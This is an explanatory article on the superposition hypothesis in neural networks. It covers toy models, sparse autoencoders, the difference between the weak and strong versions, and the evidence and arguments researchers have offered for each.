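# The superposition hypothesis in neural networks: its weak and strong versions, and the evidence for each

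## What does the superposition hypothesis say?

The superposition hypothesis is that a neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly and relying on only a few features being active at a time. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner mechanisms of trained networks, where researchers wanted to know why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The name now covers claims ranging from the weak one that the network's internal state is roughly the sum of a few directions at a time to the strong one that the whole network is organized around such directions.

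### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector for that input. Just as two numbers give a point on a page and three give a point in a room, m numbers give a point in a space of m dimensions. Nearly all claims about superposition concern the geometry of such spaces. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists 768 dimensions for the smallest GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and 12,288 for GPT-3.

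In some layers the individual entries matter. A nonlinear layer applies a simple function to each entry separately, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each of these entries is called a neuron and corresponds to one coordinate axis of the layer's space. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It has no built-in neurons. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights around it to match changes the coordinates but not the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful.

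A feature is something the network is supposed to represent, either a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", or an intermediate variable used to compute the answer. This definition is loose, and no more precise one is generally accepted. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper from the AI company Anthropic that gave the hypothesis its standard form. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which excludes anything a network discovers that people have no concept for. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular.

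The hypothesis assumes that each feature has a direction, a unit vector in activation space, and that the feature's value is the amount of that direction in the activation vector. A common example comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender. The way neurons compute is another reason to expect directions. A neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's entries, which measures the activation vector along a direction, so the next layer can read a feature stored this way in a single step.

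Some neurons respond to a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A researcher therefore can't list a network's features just by listing its neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether a subtle shared property explained this, and found that the neuron was detecting whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages browsers send to ask for web pages. Polysemantic neurons make a network's connections very hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if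 a neuron with five features connects to another with five features, the single weight between them represents 25 connections between features.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest use of "superposition" that Elhage and colleagues could find in this context is in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016), which studies words with several meanings. "Tie", for example, can be a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. Arora, Li and colleagues argued that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word. They recovered approximate sense vectors by sparse coding, which approximates each word's vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned set.

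Olah and colleagues applied the term "superposition" to the connections between neurons in a network. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. The next layer spreads this car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, where they had expected a better car detector. They took this as a sign that the mixing is in some sense deliberate, since the network already had a pure car neuron before it mixed the car feature with others. Their explanation was that the arrangement saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

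One circuit in one vision model is little evidence for a general hypothesis. Researchers also couldn't check the hypothesis against known features, because nobody knows for certain what features a trained vision model has. Elhage and colleagues solved this problem by training small networks on artificial data whose features they knew in advance.

### Why there is room

Two directions are orthogonal when they are at right angles, so their overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) is zero. A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions, but if a small overlap is allowed, the number that fit grows exponentially with m. Most accounts of superposition state this fact without elaborating, usually citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

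The lemma is nearly useless at the size of real models. Luisto calculates that in 768 dimensions, with overlaps of up to a third allowed, it guarantees only 13 directions, even though 768 orthogonal ones exist. By spreading directions apart numerically, Luisto fitted 8,000 into the same space with no overlap larger than 0.0823. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036. The largest overlap among 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions can't be less than about 0.034, a limit given by the Welch bound, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. These figures suggest that a small language model has room for roughly ten times as many directions as dimensions, with overlaps under a tenth.

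Actual word vectors do not look like this; in the smallest GPT-2, they overlap by 0.27 on average. This overlap is consistent with the hypothesis, under which a word vector combines several feature directions, so words that share features should overlap.

Fitting the directions in is the easy half. The network must also get the values back out. Suppose there are d features with values f₁ to f_d, and feature i has direction wᵢ. Collect the directions as the columns of a matrix W, and the activation vector is h = Wf, the sum of all the directions, each scaled by its feature's value. A linear readout of feature i multiplies h by some readout direction vᵢ. Shi and colleagues split the result like this, leaving aside anything in h that the features do not account for:

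vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, summing over every j other than i

The first term is the signal, and the second is interference, the error from other active features whose directions overlap with the readout direction. If the readout direction is the feature's own unit direction, the signal equals fᵢ, and the interference is the sum of the other features' values, each multiplied by its overlap with that direction.

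Sparsity matters because it keeps the formula's second term small. Features are sparse when only a few of them are active on any one input, and a feature whose value is zero adds nothing to that term. With Luisto's 8,000 directions, one other active feature of value 1 shifts the reading by at most 0.08. Twelve such features, all shifting it in the same direction, could shift it by 0.99, which would make an absent feature look fully present. The shifts usually partly cancel, but the largest possible total grows with each additional active feature. However, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that related features may overlap because they are related, in which case the overlap carries meaning.

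*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) summarizes the original hypothesis as the claim that the activation vector is a sum of many more sparse features than there are dimensions, each multiplying its own vector, with every pair of vectors nearly orthogonal. This definition does not mention neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored on two neurons, one each, and then rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the two feature directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere. The hypothesis was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but finding one does not establish superposition, and training can produce them for other reasons too.

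### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to see whether a network would arrive at superposition without anyone building it in. They made up the features. Each input is a list f of d values, and each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into fewer dimensions, h = Wf, and then tries to rebuild it:

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the directions that store the features, and its transpose Wᵀ reads the features back from h along those same directions. The list b contains adjustable offsets. Training minimizes the squared difference between f and f′, with each feature weighted by an importance that the experimenters set. As a control, they trained the same network without the ReLU.

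The control never used superposition. However sparse the data, it kept the m most important features, much as principal component analysis would, and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same with dense features, but began to use superposition as the features grew sparser. In the simplest demonstration by Elhage and colleagues, which had five features and two dimensions, the network trained on dense data stored two features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

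The pentagon shows what the ReLU contributes. Suppose every direction has length one, and only one feature is active, with value 1. Readings along the other four directions should be zero, but they are 0.31 for the two neighbouring features and −0.81 for the two on the far side. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A slightly negative offset in b reduces the positive ones. The offset also reduces the true signal, so the trained network lengthens its directions to compensate. Without the ReLU, all four errors count in full, and no other layout of five unit directions in the plane would give a smaller total squared error across the features. According to a bound that Shi and colleagues review, the squared overlaps among d unit directions in m dimensions must add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For five directions in a plane this minimum is 7.5, which is exactly the pentagon's total.

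Larger versions behaved similarly, with some odd extra structure. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and found that over a wide range of sparsity the network used half a dimension per feature, as in the antipodal pair. At other sparsities the features formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms. The network either ignored a feature, made it share dimensions with others, or gave it its own dimension, and small changes in sparsity or importance could abruptly switch a feature from one state to another.

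So ordinary training does produce superposition in at least one kind of network. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected real networks to show superposition and the mix of clean and polysemantic neurons, and were much less sure about the geometry. Their caution is justified because they chose the features, made them sparse, and trained the network only to reproduce every feature's value. A language model, by contrast, is trained to predict text, without a list of features to preserve.

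The results also depend on the details of the set-up. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, reproduced the basic results and reported that the boundaries between the three outcomes looked quite different with other activation functions. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein changed the training objective, scoring the network on one target feature per example and ignoring its errors on all the others. A network with no ReLU then gave 100 features directions in only two dimensions, and in one run 31 of them produced the highest output when presented alone. Commenters on their post objected that this makes the task far too easy, since the hard part is keeping absent features from looking present. That objection seems right for a network that has to use what it stores, but the experiment still shows that the contrast between linear and ReLU networks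 depends on how the experimenter scores the readout.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition fits on one line, and Shi and colleagues solve it exactly. Take two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Store the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that the activation vector is a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The overlap between the two directions is −1, as large as an overlap can be. Now try two decoders. One is the toy model's own, with the offsets at zero: it estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The other is the best possible linear estimate, which for f₁ works out as h/2 + p. With each feature active 1% of the time, they do this:

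| Active features | How often | h | ReLU estimate of f₁, f₂ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 |
| first only | 0.99% | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.51 |
| second only | 0.99% | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.49 |
| both | 0.01% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU decoder is perfect in the first three rows. It fails only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p², or once in ten thousand inputs. Decoders are usually scored by the share of the feature's variance they recover. Here that share is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99%, and it approaches 100% as the features get rarer.

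The linear decoder recovers half, however sparse the features are. The two features contribute equally to the variance of h, and a linear rule cannot treat positive and negative values differently. If it responds to h strongly enough to recover the first feature, it outputs a large negative value whenever the second is active. The best compromise is to respond at half strength, which gives an error of about a half whichever feature is active.

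With a ReLU, a network that shares can store both features with an average squared error of 2p², or 0.0002. Storing only the first feature and always guessing zero for the second gives an error of p, or 0.01, which is fifty times larger. Shi and colleagues note that sharing gives a lower error than this particular alternative whenever p is below one half.

Whether the first feature is represented in h depends on the decoder. The number h is the same in both columns of the table, but one decoder recovers the feature almost perfectly and the other misses half of it. This is why Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that requires overlapping directions and a single decoder, of a stated kind, that recovers every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. For the same reason, a poor score from a linear probe (a linear decoder that a researcher fits to predict a chosen property from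 activation vectors) does not show that the property is absent.

The choice of decoder also changes the capacity of a large layer. For one fixed linear map to read every combination of k active features accurately, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of k. A decoder that searches for a sparse set of features consistent with h needs a width only roughly proportional to k, given suitable directions. But that decoder isn't necessarily the right one for judging capacity. Bricken and colleagues worried that such a search could find features that the network itself cannot read, since no fast algorithm is known for the exact search. Some information cannot be recovered by any decoder. For example, if three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, a ReLU decoder can read any one active feature perfectly, but when all three are equally active, they sum to zero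 and the activation vector is identical to that of an empty input.

### From the hypothesis to sparse autoencoders

In the toy model, the feature directions can be read from W, but in a real network nobody knows the directions or how many there are. The hypothesis suggests a way to search for them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that if features are sparse, one should look for a set of directions from which a sparse combination can rebuild each activation vector. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that does this. Its encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training penalizes the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus the sum of the numbers in the list, which pushes most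 of them to zero. The learned directions make up the dictionary, and one direction together with its activation value is a latent. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 directions, eight for every neuron. The dictionary is larger than the layer because, under the hypothesis, features outnumber neurons, and few latents are active at once because features are sparse. But the training objective rewards only accurate, sparse rebuilding, and does not depend on how the network later uses its activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues accordingly left open whether a network is in some fundamental sense composed of such features, or whether they are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

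## How do the weak and strong versions differ?

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues proposed both a weak and a much stronger version of the hypothesis. In the weak version, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In the strong version, trained networks are also "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", so a small network does roughly what an imagined larger one would do with a neuron for every feature. A layer could store a great many features without the network as a whole simulating a larger one. Whether sparse autoencoders find the parts of a network or only a convenient description of it depends on which version is true.

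It helps to separate four claims, plus an explanation of why neurons are polysemantic. The names used for them here are not standard.

### Four claims and an explanation

In the weakest version, the reconstruction claim, sparse sums of nearly orthogonal directions closely approximate a layer's activation vectors, and these directions outnumber the layer's dimensions. The claim would be false if activation vectors were spread evenly over the space. For example, Luisto fitted 8,000 directions into 768 dimensions. If an activation vector pointed in a random direction, even the best 12 of those 8,000 would almost never recover more than about a quarter of its squared length.

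Unless researchers fix the dictionary size and the required accuracy beforehand, almost any result would be consistent with the claim. A dictionary with one direction for every activation vector in the data would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, makes this point about very wide SAEs and credits it to Leo Gao of OpenAI.

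The readout claim adds that later parts of the network read the values along these directions, and that the network's behavior depends on those values. The claim would be false if changing the value along one of the directions, within its normal range, affected later layers no more than an equally large change in a random direction. It would also be false if the network's output depended mainly on whatever the sparse sum leaves out.

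Networks also compute new features from old ones, such as "this text is in French and mentions a dog". According to the computation claim, a network computes more new features than it has neurons, by having each neuron contribute to several of them. The claim is false for a network in which each new feature has its own dedicated neurons. Counting dimensions can't show whether the claim is true, because several mechanisms are compatible with a width far below the number of features, as *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes.

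The organization claim is the strongest, holding that one particular set of directions accounts for nearly all of the network's computation. An important mechanism that nobody can describe in terms of those directions would refute it, as would a substantially different set that accounts for the computation equally well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list of features "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its features are atomic, meaning that they do not break down into smaller ones. They doubt that sparse autoencoders find such a list.

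The capacity explanation holds that neurons are polysemantic because features outnumber the available dimensions. If so, neurons should be less polysemantic in a network with room to give every feature its own dimension. The explanation could be false even if all four claims were true, since neurons can also become polysemantic when there is enough room. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found this, and says that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis and not an established fact.

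### How many features, and how much about each?

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes weak and strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. Superposition adds that the directions outnumber the dimensions. In the weak version, directions represent some or many of the features that a network uses, while in the strong version they represent all or the vast majority.

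Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong version much more speculative. Some readers doubted that even the weak version was well supported. Smith replied that he had meant that researchers can often find fairly uncontroversial examples of a network representing something as a direction, and he conceded that going from there to "some or many features" might be a leap.

Researchers still distinguish the two versions. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe the strong version as the view that linear features are the best representation of all concepts, and the weak version as the view that this is true of only some. They cite linear probes, SAEs and steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activation vectors to change its behavior, as evidence for the weak version. Probes and steering provide different kinds of evidence, since a successful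 probe shows that a researcher can read a property from the activation vector, while successful steering shows that a change along the direction affects what the model does.

Shi and colleagues sort claims in this second way, into six levels based on what a researcher must show about a feature. The right-hand column applies each level to the feature "this text is in French".

| Level | What a researcher must show | Example |
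|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activation vector | A probe beats always guessing "not French" |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy | A linear probe recovers 95% of the variance |
| 3. Identification | A method finds the feature's own direction from activation vectors | An SAE learns the direction that carries "French" |
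| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation vector | The model continues French text equally well from rebuilt vectors |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behavior through the claimed pathway | Suppressing "French" makes the model switch languages, by way of the layers that the researcher named |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An account in terms of features predicts the results of changes that it was not fitted to | The account correctly predicts what happens when "German" replaces "French" |

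Claims can differ on two scales, how many features they cover and how much they assert about each. Evidence can rank high on one and low on the other. Researchers have found a single direction in chat models that affects whether the model refuses a request. That result ranks high on the second scale, that of Shi and colleagues, but it concerns only one feature. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on one of its models. Rebuilding activation vectors from a dictionary that large covers far more of what the model represents, but it doesn't show that the model uses any particular latent, and adding more latents wouldn't change that.

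The four claims differ on both scales. The reconstruction claim covers nearly the whole activation vector but implies little about any one direction, while the readout claim implies more about each. The organization claim is near the top of both scales because it requires a faithful account of how the network works that covers nearly everything. The computation claim fits neither scale well because it is about the number of new features relative to the number of neurons. Calling a version "strong" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies in what respect.

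Shi and colleagues also warn that each of their levels does not always imply the ones before it. A decoder can recover a feature's value even when the data do not determine the feature's direction, which satisfies level 2 but not level 3. A reconstruction can preserve the model's behavior without reproducing the original computation, which satisfies level 4 but not level 6. A small example with colored shapes shows how both can happen.

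### Six directions or nine

Suppose a network represents circles, triangles and squares, each red, blue or green. It has six directions, one for each color and one for each shape, all at right angles to one another. The activation vector for a red circle is the sum of the "red" and "circle" directions. Later layers read color and shape separately.

Smith uses this case to show what can go wrong when a dictionary has too many entries. A nine-entry dictionary can have a separate direction for each combination, such as "red circle" or "red square". Both this dictionary and the six-entry one rebuild every activation vector perfectly, but the nine-entry one is sparser because it uses one active latent per vector instead of two. The usual SAE training penalty, the sum of the latents' values, is also lower for the nine-entry dictionary. If all directions have length one, the six-entry dictionary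 uses two latents of value 1, for a total of 2, while the nine-entry dictionary uses one latent of value √2, or about 1.41.

A researcher who trained an SAE with nine latents on this network could therefore report more directions than dimensions, even though the network has only six orthogonal features in six dimensions. The reconstruction claim as defined above excludes these nine directions because it requires them to be nearly orthogonal, and "red circle" and "red square" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. But standard SAE training doesn't impose that requirement.

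Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested a smaller case in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Their data had two groups of two features, and each example contained one feature from each group. They trained a toy network with two hidden dimensions, which stored each group as a pair of opposite directions, and then trained SAEs on its activation vectors. The SAEs learned the combinations instead of the individual features, and changing the learning rate or the strength of the sparsity penalty did not reliably fix this. A penalty on overlapping directions did not help either, because the four combined directions are the four true ones rotated by 45 degrees and so are just as far apart.

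Anders and colleagues raised the objection that if features only ever occur in pairs, the pairs are the real features, and they changed the data so that 75% of examples contained a single feature. The SAEs then found the true features more often, but still not reliably. The researchers expected the problem to fade with larger groups, because the number of combinations grows with the square of the group size and each combination becomes rarer. So the experiment shows that the error can happen, but not how common it is in a language model.

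Sparsity can also favor the separate features. If three colors and three shapes are present at once, and every possible pairing activates its own latent, nine latents are active instead of six. But Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued in a discussion of its post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* that even then the sparser dictionary doesn't necessarily contain the features the network uses. The network might use the combinations because they suit a later computation, and an SAE trained on one layer can't detect this.

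One reader of the Apollo post thought the difference hardly mattered, because adding up the effects of "red circle", "red triangle" and "red square" gives the effect of "red". A researcher who knows the combinations could therefore still work out what the network is doing. Apollo replied that the same defense would work for plain neurons, since every feature is some combination of neurons, and the purpose of a dictionary is to find the combinations the network uses. Apollo's answer seems right if the aim is to establish the readout claim, but the reader has a point for someone who only wants to know whether a model is representing something red.

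The opposite mistake is to credit a network with a feature it doesn't have because a linear probe succeeds. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) used Thorpe's 1989 example of colored shapes and considered a network with a separate neuron for every combination of color and shape. A linear probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the neurons for red shapes, but Olah argues that this network shouldn't count as having a "red" feature.

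The two networks also differ in what they can compute in the next step. If a network has a neuron for every combination of color and shape, a later neuron can respond to red circles and blue squares but not to red squares or blue circles. If it has separate directions for color and shape, no single weighted sum can do this. The sums for a red circle and a blue square add up to the same total as the sums for a red square and a blue circle, because both pairs contain one red, one blue, one circle and one square. The first two sums therefore cannot both be above a threshold while the other two are below it.

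### Where one claim holds and the next fails

The nine combinations can reconstruct the activation vectors, but the network doesn't use them. The Apollo post gives a simpler, hypothetical example, in which a network takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, although the points (x, y) in its data always lie on a complicated curve. Someone who studies the activation vectors will find the curve, and a dictionary could describe it segment by segment, but the network doesn't use it. The post calls such structure "features of the activations", as opposed to "features of the model".

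The toy model from Elhage and colleagues shows how a network can read out features without shared computation. The network that stores five features as a pentagon has five output ReLUs, one for each feature, so no ReLU has to be shared. It also computes no new features. The experiment therefore supports claims about storing and reading features, but the claim about computation needs separate evidence.

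A network could also satisfy the computation claim in some layers without being organized around a single set of directions. One circuit might read an activation vector along directions for "cat" and "dog", while another reads the same vector along directions for size and furriness. Either circuit would look messy if described using the other's directions, even though it looks simple when described using its own.

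The readout claim could also hold for one direction while the reconstruction claim failed for the layer. A network might read that direction very reliably, as chat models seem to do with refusal, even if the rest of its activation vector were not a sparse sum of anything.

### Must every direction have a name?

None of the four claims requires that people can name each direction. Smith treats this as a separate assumption, which he calls monosemanticity: every variable a network represents has a single meaning in a good description of the network. It is easy to make this assumption without noticing. Elhage and colleagues list four increasingly strict properties that a network's representations might have. The first, which they consider the most important, is that activation vectors break down into features that can be understood independently. The second adds that these features are directions.

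It is hard to define what counts as a single meaning. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether a network with a feature for dogs should have another for greyhounds. He also describes a variable that would be simple but hard to name, like the counter that many computer programs keep when they repeat a step a set number of times. The counter has a clear job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so nobody would understand it by looking at those. A network might use a direction to represent something similar.

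Smith found a milder version of the problem in Pythia, a family of small language models. When he studied how they handle relative clauses, several SAE latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But when he looked at the texts that activated these latents most strongly across the whole dataset, many of the latents appeared to have a more specific role. He concluded that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which need not be the same everywhere.

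The assumption that features have nameable meanings is independent of the linear hypothesis. A network could compute entirely with directions that nobody can interpret, or represent familiar concepts in some format other than directions. Researchers often grade a dictionary by how well a short description fits the texts that activate each latent. A good grade supports the assumption, but is little evidence that the network uses the latent.

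Together, this assumption and the strong linear hypothesis lead to the view that a long enough catalog of features would completely describe a model. Smith called this the strong feature hypothesis. It matters for AI safety because some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and check whether each was safe, which requires a complete list. Smith thought the more modest aim of finding examples of worrying features could succeed even if the strong hypothesis were false.

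### Smith's case against the strong version

Anthropic's researchers had speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million in their dictionary. Smith thought a key motive for this view was that models can recall facts for which nobody had found a feature. This inference works only if a network needs a feature for every fact it can recall, and he argued that it doesn't.

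His argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. A system represents something explicitly when some working part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet can stand for a price. It represents something tacitly when it behaves in the right way without any such part. Someone choosing a legal move in chess may picture the board, but choosing a move on the pictured board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. At some point they must simply be able to choose a legal move, or they would need an endless series of inner boards. Similarly, a network might play only legal knight moves because of many circuits and rules of thumb, with no feature for the rule about knights.

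Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. If AlphaZero prefers a move because it has searched 200 moves ahead, the reasons for its choice may not be stored anywhere inside it. This example has limited relevance to language models, because AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that uses its neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

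The knight example is better, though it counts more against the idea of a complete catalog than against the organization claim. The rule about knights could lie in the weights that connect features for pieces and squares, in which case no feature would mean "knights move in an L". Every intermediate value in the calculation might still be a value along some direction, and one set of directions might account for nearly all of the computation.

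Smith also argued that naming a feature often postpones the explanation. If someone asks how a network recognizes Arabic, "with an Arabic feature" is only part of an answer. The feature might respond to Arabic letters, or it might respond to grammar, which would be much harder to explain. In a later review of the essay, he asked how a feature understands a concept if a model understands the concept by activating that feature. He thought this regress had probably always been fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include nameable meanings.

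That verdict seems too strong for some of them. The regress stops if a network builds complicated features from simpler ones, for example by using letters to detect words and words to detect a language. If each step needs only weighted sums and a ReLU, no step requires understanding. The argument does show that a list of labels doesn't explain a network, because the explanation is in how the network computes each feature from simpler ones.

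In the comments on the essay, one reader thought that existing techniques couldn't distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't interpret. Smith agreed that linearity and interpretability were separate ideas and that testing linearity alone would be hard. He suggested that a structure that clearly does some algorithmic work but doesn't fit the model of one direction per feature would count against it, and he pointed to published evidence that some features need more than one direction. He also thought that the strong versions predicted a set of true features that a wide or well-tuned enough SAE should converge on, and he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models.

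Another reader asked whether the nonlinear layers of an ordinary transformer were already a counterexample. Smith answered that the toy model had encouraged people to think that such layers approximately operate on directions and that anything that doesn't fit this description acts like noise. If the strong version is right, removing that noise should have little effect on a model's behavior, which can be tested.

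The reader who brought up features that people can't interpret had also studied steering with collaborators, and reported that many concepts steered poorly. The reader considered this weak evidence against the strong version, but admitted that the inference wasn't rigorous. Poor steering could also mean that the researchers had found the wrong direction.

Smith wrote the review for an annual exercise on the forum LessWrong, in which members reassess older posts. He judged that his general argument had been correct and that he should have been more confident and said in the title that the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. He also said the view had become much less common among interpretability researchers. The review contains no new experiment, and Smith's added confidence rests largely on the regress argument, which is aimed at features with fixed meanings. He regretted not separating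 the variants more clearly. He was still skeptical of the variant in which a network works mainly with directions, whatever they mean, but found it more defensible and more interesting.

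## What does it prove that activations can be rebuilt from a few directions?

The reconstruction claim is only about activation vectors, so researchers can test it without knowing how the network uses them. They train a sparse autoencoder and measure how closely it rebuilds the vectors from a few active latents. A good result supports the claim only if random directions would do clearly worse, and it is evidence about what the network learned only if an untrained network gives a different result. Dictionaries for trained language models easily outperform random directions, but the usual scores are often similar for trained and untrained networks.

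### How researchers train and score a dictionary

If x is an activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's rebuilt version of it, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the latents' values, then classic SAE training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The sparsity penalty, whose strength is λ, also makes the latent values too small. Suppose x is exactly one dictionary direction with a value of 1. If the SAE gives that direction the value a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2.

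The developers of Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, changed the penalty to reduce this shrinkage, as Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*. Other designs have no penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values for each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE keeps k per input on average.

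Researchers usually report the accuracy of the rebuilt vectors as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean of the activation vectors. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean every time. Researchers also report the average number of active latents per input.

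Researchers also rate how interpretable the latents are, usually with the help of language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated a latent and asked it for a short description. A separate copy of the model then used the description to guess which of 100 new texts activated the latent. Half of the new texts did, so random guessing would score 0.5. Many researchers have taken high ratings as a sign that an SAE has found the network's real features.

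### The founding results

Arora and colleagues trained 300-dimensional word vectors on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia (a token is a word or a piece of one). They used sparse coding to approximate each word's vector with at most five of about 2,000 directions. They chose 2,000 because, with that number, runs from different random starting points found many of the same directions. Allowing more than five directions per word often added ones that matched none of the word's senses.

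They also had a theory of why the sums should exist. A word's vector reflects the average of the contexts in which the word appears, so the vector for a word with two senses should be a weighted average of two sense vectors, with more weight on the sense that appears more often. To test this, they picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout the text, and trained a vector for it. Each made-up word therefore had two senses whose vectors they already knew. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and trained vectors was about 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

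In another test, the algorithm had to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20 candidates. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, doing about as well as graduate students who were not native English speakers.

The made-up words are unusually good evidence because the researchers knew which senses each one combined. But a word vector covers every use of a word, so it is bound to mix the word's senses. In a transformer, an activation vector represents one occurrence of a word in one context, so we don't have the same reason to expect it to be a sum.

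Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer instead of word vectors. One of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if you see only the strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't even guess what the neuron represented.

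One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. That share was 98% at high activation and 25% when the latent was barely active. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure a dictionary's quality but found nothing satisfactory, so they relied on several measures and their own inspection. One of these measures, the model's performance when it runs on rebuilt vectors, is more relevant to the readout claim.

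In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large model then in commercial use. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This left about 12 million in use in the largest.

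Randomly chosen latents were again easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. For 82% of the latents checked, the most similar neuron in earlier layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the latents weren't just copies of those neurons. Some latents responded to images of the thing they represented, although the SAEs had been trained only on text, so those latents can't just be memorized pieces of text.

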